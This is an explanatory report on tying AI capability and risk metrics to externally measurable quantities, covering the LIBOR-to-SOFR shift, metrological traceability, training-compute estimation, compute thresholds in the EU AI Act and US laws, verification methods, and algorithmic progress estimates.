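# Tying AI capability and risk metrics to externally measurable quantities

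## What makes an AI metric externally anchored?

AI developers publish many figures about their systems, such as test scores, the amount of computation used in training, and the share of company code that AI now writes. Governments, investors and researchers use these figures to judge what AI systems can do and how much risk they carry. A metric is such a figure together with the procedure that produces it. Most AI metrics measure a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the property of interest. For example, programming skill cannot be measured directly, so evaluators count the programming tasks that a model completes.

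A metric is externally anchored when it depends on a quantity that someone other than the developer can measure, such as computing power, human working time or the result of a test run by an independent body. Anchors matter because metrics can drift or be gamed. A metric drifts when the meaning of a given value changes over time. Gaming a metric means raising or lowering it without a corresponding change in the property it is supposed to measure.

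Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, made the classic statement about gaming in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). He was writing about monetary policy. Central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply, and commercial banks responded with new instruments that the official count left out. As *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving* (2025) recounts, the count was then no longer a useful guide to policy. Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) adds that the regularity had been real but depended on the institutions of the time. Similarly, an AI model's test score may track general skill quite well until developers start to train the model on material that resembles the test.

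### A case from finance: LIBOR and SOFR

Financial regulators have already replaced a self-reported figure with an anchored one. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was meant to show the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. Each business day, a small panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs, and an industry association calculated the published rate from those estimates. An estimated $400 trillion of financial contracts once referred to LIBOR, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

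The banks that supplied the readings also had a stake in the result. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2012) ordered Barclays to pay $200 million and described two motives. From at least mid-2005, traders asked the colleagues who filed the bank's submissions to move them up or down to benefit the traders' own derivatives positions. During the financial crisis, senior managers had the submissions lowered because a high figure would have suggested that other banks saw Barclays as a bad risk. AI developers have comparable incentives, since a high capability score attracts customers and a low danger score avoids scrutiny.

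Besides dishonesty, LIBOR suffered from a lack of transactions to base it on. In *The future of LIBOR*, a speech he gave as head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bailey (2017) said that governance had improved a great deal since 2013 but that the underlying market had shrunk greatly. For one combination of currency and loan length, around a dozen banks submitted rates every business day, but between them they had carried out only fifteen transactions of potentially qualifying size in all of 2016. The banks filled the gap with "expert judgement", and even an honest submitter had almost nothing to check that judgement against.

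The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2013) had already set out the remedy, which was to base benchmarks on prices "anchored by observable transactions" between independent parties. The US dollar replacement was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. The New York Fed collects records of actual trades and takes their volume-weighted median, the rate with half of the dollars lent on either side (*Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*). Trading volume averaged about $800 billion in the first three months of publication in 2018, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *SOFR* entry. A trader who wanted to shift the median would therefore have to trade very large sums at off-market rates, and would lose money doing so.

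The change removed the panel, and with it the interested party's discretion over the reading, but the administrator still decides which trades count. In its *Statement Regarding Modifications to the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) Methodology* (2024), the New York Fed announced that it would exclude trades between affiliated institutions and discard the lowest-rate 20 percent of volume in one segment of the market. The trim was meant to limit the effect of loans made at low rates to get hold of a particular security. The bank did not revise the official values it had already published, so the series contains a break. But it consulted on the new method beforehand and gave the date of the switch, so any user can take the break into account.

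The move from LIBOR to SOFR also changed what the number measures, which is part of why the new number is sturdier. LIBOR included a premium for the risk that a bank might fail, and investors used the gap between LIBOR and risk-free rates to gauge stress in the banking system, as *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* describes. SOFR, a rate for secured overnight loans, does not include that premium. When the FCA needed a temporary stand-in for dollar LIBOR, it required a formula that added a fixed spread to a SOFR-based rate. Its notice *US dollar LIBOR panel has now ceased* (2023) described the result as "permanently unrepresentative" of the old market.

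Transactions do not rule out manipulation either. IOSCO has documented that some currency benchmarks use data from completed trades, yet CFTC (2015) announced a $400 million penalty against Barclays for attempted manipulation and false reporting of foreign-exchange benchmark rates. An anchor makes a metric harder to game and makes gaming easier to detect. How much harder depends on the depth of the market or, in AI, on the design of the test.

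### Three questions to ask of a metric

The LIBOR case suggests three questions for any AI metric:

1. Does the quantity exist outside the developer's records?
2. Who operates the instrument?
3. Can someone else repeat the reading?

A metric can do well on one question and badly on another. SOFR does well on the first two because several institutions hold records of the trades, and a central bank with no trading position to protect calculates the rate. It is weaker on repetition because only a body with access to the transaction-level data can redo the calculation.

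A developer's statement that AI writes most of its code may well be true, but it has no external anchor. The code is in private repositories, company staff decide what counts as written by AI, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and some laws use it as a threshold for imposing duties. Training requires chips, electricity and time, all of which leave traces outside the developer's own records. However, the developer usually holds the detailed logs, so an outsider is more likely to produce an independent estimate than to repeat the developer's measurement.

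A benchmark's owner can also verify scores. ARC Prize, a foundation that maintains puzzle benchmarks for AI systems, runs models itself before it lists their scores as verified. This means an outsider takes the measurement and can repeat it for as long as the developer keeps the same model available. Such verification confirms the score, but it doesn't show how much success at puzzles indicates about success at other work. That is a question of validity, meaning how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture.

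*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, divides validity into three parts. Internal validity is whether a test measures real capability or only skill at taking the test. External validity is whether the result carries over to real-world use. Construct validity is whether the test captures an abstract concept such as deception. The paper describes existing benchmarks and audits as often weak on all three. An external anchor does not directly improve any of the three kinds of validity, because an outsider can accurately repeat an invalid test.

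### Traceability and uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a stricter version of an anchor, called *metrological traceability*. In the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the result's uncertainty. Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with the known values of a standard, then using the comparison to correct later readings. For example, an inspector checks a shop's scale against a set of weights, a laboratory has checked those weights against more accurate ones, and the chain ends at the definition of the kilogram. Two shops can then compare their results even if they have never had any contact.

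The reference at the end of the chain can be a physical unit or, as Theodorsson (2022) notes in *What metrological traceability is and what it is not*, the certified value of a reference material, which many medical laboratories use. The JCGM requires the record to state when the reference was used, which is sensible because references can change. Whoever reports a result must show that it is traceable. The policy of NIST, the US standards institute, makes other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results.

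Measurement uncertainty, stated alongside a reading, describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. Every link in the chain adds to it. A reading without a stated uncertainty is hard to use, because the reader cannot tell whether a difference between two readings reflects a real difference in the quantity.

AI evaluation mostly lacks these habits. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued that a benchmark is an instrument and that its makers should publish characteristics such as its precision and resolution, as makers of other instruments do. Precision is the agreement between repeated readings, and resolution is the smallest difference the instrument can detect. Their example was WS353, a widely used set of 353 word pairs that human raters had scored for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers tested a system by checking how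 closely its ranking of the pairs matched the ranking by average human score.

The human scores were noisy. The typical standard deviation for a pair was 1.7 points on the ten-point scale, and pairs that differed by less than about 1.8 points could easily swap ranks. Welty and colleagues then took four published systems, whose reported correlations with the human averages ran from 0.739 to 0.841, and compared each system with each rater separately. No pair of systems differed significantly. On this analysis, the dataset could not resolve a difference that the literature had presented as progress. The test may be somewhat harsh, because it appears to treat the four sets of scores as independent samples although all four were computed against the same raters. A comparison matched rater by rater would have been more sensitive. The analysis was possible only because WS353 had been published with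 its individual ratings.

### Two kinds of drift

A metric can drift when its measurement procedure changes. Welty and colleagues argue, as metrologists do, that any change to the procedure, even to the guidelines for raters, creates a new instrument. AI benchmarks often change this way while keeping the same name, as when their owners correct faulty tasks or testers give the model better tools and more attempts. The New York Fed's revision of SOFR is another example of a procedural change. Owners can manage this kind of drift by documenting each version and re-testing some older models on the new one.

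A metric can also drift while its unit stays fixed, because the unit's relation to capability or risk can change. A floating-point operation is the same today as it was ten years ago, but if training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, and a compute figure that once identified the most capable systems no longer does. Calibrating the instrument won't reveal this change, because the instrument is working correctly, so someone has to measure the relation itself repeatedly.

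WS353 shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of time from those of procedure. When Welty and colleagues collected the ratings again with the original guidelines, the average similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, while "king" and "cabbage" stayed at 0.23. Many of the pairs that changed most contained names of people or organisations, and the passage of time is a likely explanation. But 50 online workers had also replaced the original panel of raters, so part of the shift may be procedural. When the team scored the four systems against the new ratings, the systems kept their order but their scores changed a great deal. The lowest-scoring system on the original ratings scored higher than the best system did on a later repetition, so comparing scores across versions would have been badly misleading.

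### What each scale permits

A metric's scale type determines which comparisons it supports. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the standard classification of scale types to AI. This classification sorts scales by which transformations of the numbers preserve their meaning.

| Scale | What one may do to the numbers | AI example | Statement it permits |
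|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Apply any function that keeps the order | Rank on a leaderboard | "A is better than B" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add any constant | Capability score from a statistical model of test results | "A leads B by twice as much as B leads C" |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Training time, energy use | "A took twice as much energy as B" |

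Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale for capability itself, with a true zero. Suppose three models score 100, 80 and 40 on an interval scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so the scores could equally be 200, 180 and 140. The gap between the second and third models is still twice the gap between the first and second, but the second model's score is now only about 1.3 times the third's, instead of double. Using a proxy that has a ratio scale does not solve this problem, because using twice the compute or solving twice as many test tasks does not show that a model is twice as capable.

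Even a ranking of AI systems requires consistent comparisons. If A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. But three systems could finish in the order A, B, C at coding, B, C, A at mathematics, and C, A, B at law. A then beats B in two of the three subjects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so these pairwise results give no consistent ranking. An average would produce one, but the choice of weights would decide the winner. Perrier counts such inconsistent or incomplete orderings among the main obstacles to any single scale of AI capability.

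More broadly, Perrier proposes a formal measurement theory for AI that would require researchers to state what they are measuring, and on which scale, before they compare systems. The proposal is not yet a working method, but it usefully divides AI systems into layers. At the bottom is the physical layer, where engineers can measure voltage and energy with instruments traceable to international units. Above it are the software, the model's internal numbers and its behaviour on tasks. At the top are properties such as alignment with human values, which researchers can only infer from patterns of behaviour, much as psychologists infer personality. Because many AI systems are proprietary, outsiders may see only their outputs. Training compute belongs near the bottom. It is a count with a true zero, and an analyst can work it out from chips and running time.

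## How is training compute measured, and who can check the figure?

An analyst can count the operations in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two results should roughly agree. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators ask developers for both figures.

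### Counting from the model

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. This step, the forward pass, produces a prediction. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

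*Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula omits some operations, mainly those that relate tokens to one another, which become more numerous as texts get longer. The omission usually makes little difference. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose details Meta published, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation.

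The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Only the active parameters belong in the formula. If the example model activated 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would overestimate the training compute tenfold.

### Counting from the hardware

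The second method multiplies four quantities:

*Training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

A chip's peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes, is the number of operations per second it could perform under ideal conditions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips wait part of the time for data or for the results of earlier steps. If 20,000 H100s run at 40 percent utilisation, they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish the example run in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days.

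An outsider may be able to find out how many chips a developer used and for how long, but utilisation is usually known only inside the company. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. At those rates, a training run on 20,000 chips for 17 days could have used anywhere from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ lies between those figures, so the outsider could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

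The range widens further if the dates are uncertain. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so an outsider who knew only that a run used 20,000 chips would estimate its compute at between 2 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixfold spread.

Regulators also have to assume a utilisation rate when developers do not disclose it. In an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) estimated the training compute of several small models from public information. The developer of one model had disclosed 370,000 hours of H100 time but apparently not the utilisation. The Commission assumed 50 percent and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation of 20 to 60 percent would give between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

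Number formats are another source of error. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and each halving of the length roughly doubles the peak speed. An outsider who assumes 16-bit numbers when the developer used 8-bit ones will therefore estimate about half the true compute.

### Which operations count as training

Training compute is simple to calculate once everyone agrees on which operations belong to the training run. The EU AI Act bases its threshold on "cumulative" training compute, and a recital mentions pre-training (the long main run on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exclusions.

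| Item | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| Number formats | Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Excluded |
| Model evaluations and safety testing | Excluded |
| Synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Included, even for samples it discards |
| Synthetic data that is publicly available | Excluded |
| Training of a separate "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | Excluded |
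| Training of reward models, which score the new model's answers | Excluded |
| Any operation that directly contributes to parameter updates | Included |

The rule on synthetic data can change the total considerably. In the Commission's own example, a developer has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best ten for training. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the model writing the samples is the same size as the one being trained, and the samples are equally long, writing all 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on the ten takes 60. An outsider who applied the six-operations formula to the training tokens would miss more than three quarters of this compute.

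Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count, although they acknowledged that the recital suggests including it. The Commission's rule is closer to the wording of the Act but harder to check, because an auditor who looks at a dataset has trouble telling which texts a model wrote and cannot see how many drafts the developer threw away.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones, is the least settled case. The annex does not name it. The parameter updates clearly count, and training a separate reward model clearly does not. The attempts probably count under the general rule, since the model could not improve without them. They can account for much of the compute, so it would help if the Commission said explicitly that they count.

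Post-training may now use enough compute that leaving it out could decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. There was once a good case for leaving it out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cited an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

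Responsibility for the count can depend on who modifies a released model. According to the law firm summary in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, but an outside company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

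Finally, the Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. This is a reasonable allowance for estimates made before training ends, but it means that a developer could honestly report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, for a run that actually took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute mainly to decide which developers owe extra duties.

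| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
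| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | Issued in October 2023, rescinded in January 2025 |

In the EU, developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how they estimated the compute (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

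SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as for the original training run. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is now low by the standards of leading developers. Erben and colleagues estimated that this much compute costs roughly $7 million, and recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on a manageable number of models. That number is very uncertain. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, depending on the method and the date. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, but it was still 10²⁵ in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed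 the rules.

Ansari also found that the EU and US rules relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. The EU can at least demand documents. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based and model-based figures, and treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a violation. The comparison would catch careless errors, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a moderate understatement would pass. A developer could also invent inputs that agree with each other, and catching that would require evidence from someone else.

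### What outsiders can observe

Published compute figures have become scarce for the models that matter most. Erben and colleagues describe compute reporting as unusual among developers. They found that DeepSeek was the only company with a specialised reasoning model that had shared detailed information about training methods or compute allocation. The usual figure for training OpenAI's GPT-4, about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, comes from an outside report. Epoch AI maintains a public database of compute estimates, and where developers have disclosed enough to use both methods, the two give similar results. For closed models, an estimator has to guess at least some of the inputs, and the error ranges above apply in full.

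Chip sales set an upper limit on a company's total compute. Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, which makes them easier to track than most industrial goods, and analysts can already study customs records and company announcements. The limit can be far above the compute used to train any one model. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Running all of them for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation would yield about 10²⁷ FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s, less than 5 percent of that number, and took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A proposed registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal would narrow the estimate, and Ansari considers it feasible in the near term.

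**Cloud providers' records.** Many developers rent their chips, and the provider records chip types, hours of use, network connections and power draw for billing. These records are the best available check on a developer's own figure because they already exist and come from another company. They can also help identify what the chips were doing. In one test that Ansari cites, software using only signals such as power and network use recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a customer trying to disguise the work.

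Regulators mostly lack a right to see these records. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the EU AI Act gives regulators this authority, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. The rescinded US order would have required American cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The provider is sometimes the developer itself or a close business partner, in which case its records are hardly independent. A customer who wants to stay below a threshold can also split the work between several providers.

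**Power and satellite images.** A data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If a site draws 28 megawatts, and each chip with its share of servers and cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site holds about 20,000 chips. Facilities already meter their electricity, and satellites can show construction and, with infrared sensors, waste heat. Together these can reveal a large undeclared site. But electricity use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate modelling or from running finished models for customers. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based method would raise a false alarm, and regulators would need one before basing decisions on the method.

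The rescinded US order also required companies to report to the government any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The first cluster of that size, which xAI built in Memphis, opened in 2024. Even a complete list of such clusters would show only where a large run could take place, not how much compute any particular model used.

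**On-site inspection.** Inspectors need no new technology to enter a building and count chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how they could compare chip identifiers with a declared inventory and study activity logs. This approach follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add security cameras, which would show whether chips leave the site between visits. They believe inspections could start immediately if governments granted access, but no government has yet agreed to routine inspections of this kind.

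**Reports from the chips.** The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them, so they are useful only if the owner cooperates. A trustworthy meter would need protection against tampering. One design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. No working prototype existed at the time of Ansari's review. The review cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have the feature.

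A simpler proposal is to verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari considers the software version feasible soon. Location checks would help enforce export controls and confirm that declared chips are where their owner says they are, but they would not show how large a training run was. Scher and Thiergart also point out that anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location.

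### Declared and undeclared compute

Verification is hardest between rival states, since a government has far more means of deception than a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says inspectors must check both that the declared uses of large amounts of compute are truthful and that there are no undeclared ones. Checking only the declared uses would achieve little, because a state could move a forbidden training run to a secret site or to unreported hours at a known one.

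Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a way to deal with unreported chip-hours. Each data centre keeps a register of its work, and the verifier confirms as many entries as possible. If the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the site has shown that it complied.

In the example run, a site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the verifier has confirmed how the site used 10 million of them. Even at 60 percent utilisation, the remaining 4.4 million could supply only about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the EU threshold. But two such sites could together exceed it if a developer could split one training run between them, and methods for doing so are improving. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across all sites. Scher and Thiergart also think tracking chips from the factory onwards is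 more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, partly because many small sites may soon be able to do the work of a large one.

Confirming an entry in the register is itself difficult, because the evidence includes a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a layered system to get around this. It combines four kinds of technique:

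- *Unilateral monitoring*, such as satellite images and intelligence work, which would help to expose sites that a state had not declared.
- *On-chip mechanisms*, which are security features inside the AI chips.
- *Off-chip mechanisms*, which are separate devices elsewhere in the data centre, for example in its network equipment.
- *Personnel-based methods*, which draw on people who know about the work.

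The proposal's main technical component is a neutral data centre that the states build and secure together. While a state trains a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix the content of the data without revealing it. The state later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where a program checks it against the commitments so that the state cannot substitute a more harmless-looking version. The program then runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building. To check a compute figure, the centre could repeat selected parts of the training and test whether they produce the same parameters as the declared run.

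Harack and colleagues describe two sources for the commitments. The first is confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that protects data during processing and lets the chip prove which program it ran. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, and Ansari reports that the feature does not yet support workloads spread over several, although Nvidia has indicated that it will add this. The second source is new network hardware that would record the traffic between chips. It would avoid that limitation, but it still has to be built, and its cost at scale is unknown.

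The proposals differ on how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. They believe developers might finish some off-chip devices within months. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research first. Baker and colleagues think technical methods will remain open to circumvention until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to detect code that imitates a legitimate training run. Their caution seems justified, since nobody has yet tested a complete system against a capable adversary. Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, such as that states could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, but their five-year figure still depends on a political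 commitment that no government has made.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, and whistleblowing is the most practical for domestic law as well. A large training run involves many people, and EU whistleblower protections already cover breaches of the AI Act. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many employees know the true figure and whether any of them is willing to report it.

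## How well does training compute track capability and risk?

Legislators chose training compute because it predicts a model's capability fairly well. Language models make smaller errors in predicting text when developers train them with more compute, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at coding, mathematics and other tasks. But each curve describes one way of building models, and it shifts when developers find better methods.

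### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss measures how far those probabilities were from what the text actually contained, so a lower loss means better prediction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

*Loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

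Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and a finite dataset. Researchers estimate the constants from models they have already trained.

Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters (N) and more tokens (D). If both exponents are 0.3, the developer does best to increase N and D in the same proportion, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each. Both error terms then shrink by 29 percent, and another cut of 29 percent takes another tenfold increase in compute. This regularity lets a developer predict roughly what a larger model will achieve before training it, and lets a regulator set a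 threshold before anyone has trained a model that reaches it.

Loss is only indirectly related to risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.9 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.73.

The later links are probably weaker than that. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although further scaling sometimes reversed the decline. On other tasks, performance jumps suddenly while loss falls smoothly, partly because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with failures. A count of operations contains no information about any of this, so Heim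 and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

### Algorithmic progress

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Better algorithms and better training data account for the difference. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, a tenfold reduction takes:

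*Years = ln 10 / ln g*

Estimates of g vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They replaced N and D in the scaling law with "effective" values that grow at a constant rate each year, and fitted the growth rates to the data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, or an annual fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

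*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put many benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* came out the same month from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median slope implied a 16-fold fall each year, and an average with weights chosen by the author implied about 60-fold.

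| Estimate | Annual fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years for a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 400.

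The gap is partly because the studies measured different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pre-training and judged models by their loss on standard collections of text. MIRI's figure covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and is based on benchmark scores. It also describes catch-up progress, the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first because later developers can learn from published methods and the earlier model's outputs.

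The data are also sparse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review essay, puts published estimates of yearly improvement between 1.1-fold and 300-fold once their error bars are included. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so many trend lines are based on only a handful of models. One such line implied a 30,000-fold improvement each year. More elaborate statistical models need fewer trend lines but stronger assumptions. One of these, from an earlier paper by the same author, assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. This is plainly false, and a critic calculated that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks also make progress look faster than it is.

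The essay guesses that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Within that interval, a tenfold fall could take from seven months to more than three years. The MIRI piece forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an interval from twofold to 200-fold. It seems safe to say that the requirement falls quickly, but both ranges are too wide to use for setting a legal threshold.

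Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Epoch AI recounts, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because this advantage grows with the size of the run, some of the apparent progress from new ideas may come from developers using a few old ones at larger scale. The switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute. However, none of the experiments exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

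### Inference, distillation and reinforcement learning

Training thresholds do not count the compute a model uses each time it runs, but this inference compute can make the model considerably more capable, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if its user paid for ten times the usual inference. The gains often level off after inference compute has increased by a few orders of magnitude.

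Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, cites DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. It was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 shows that a model can match a leading competitor while staying well below the threshold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, because DeepSeek had also trained it to reason.

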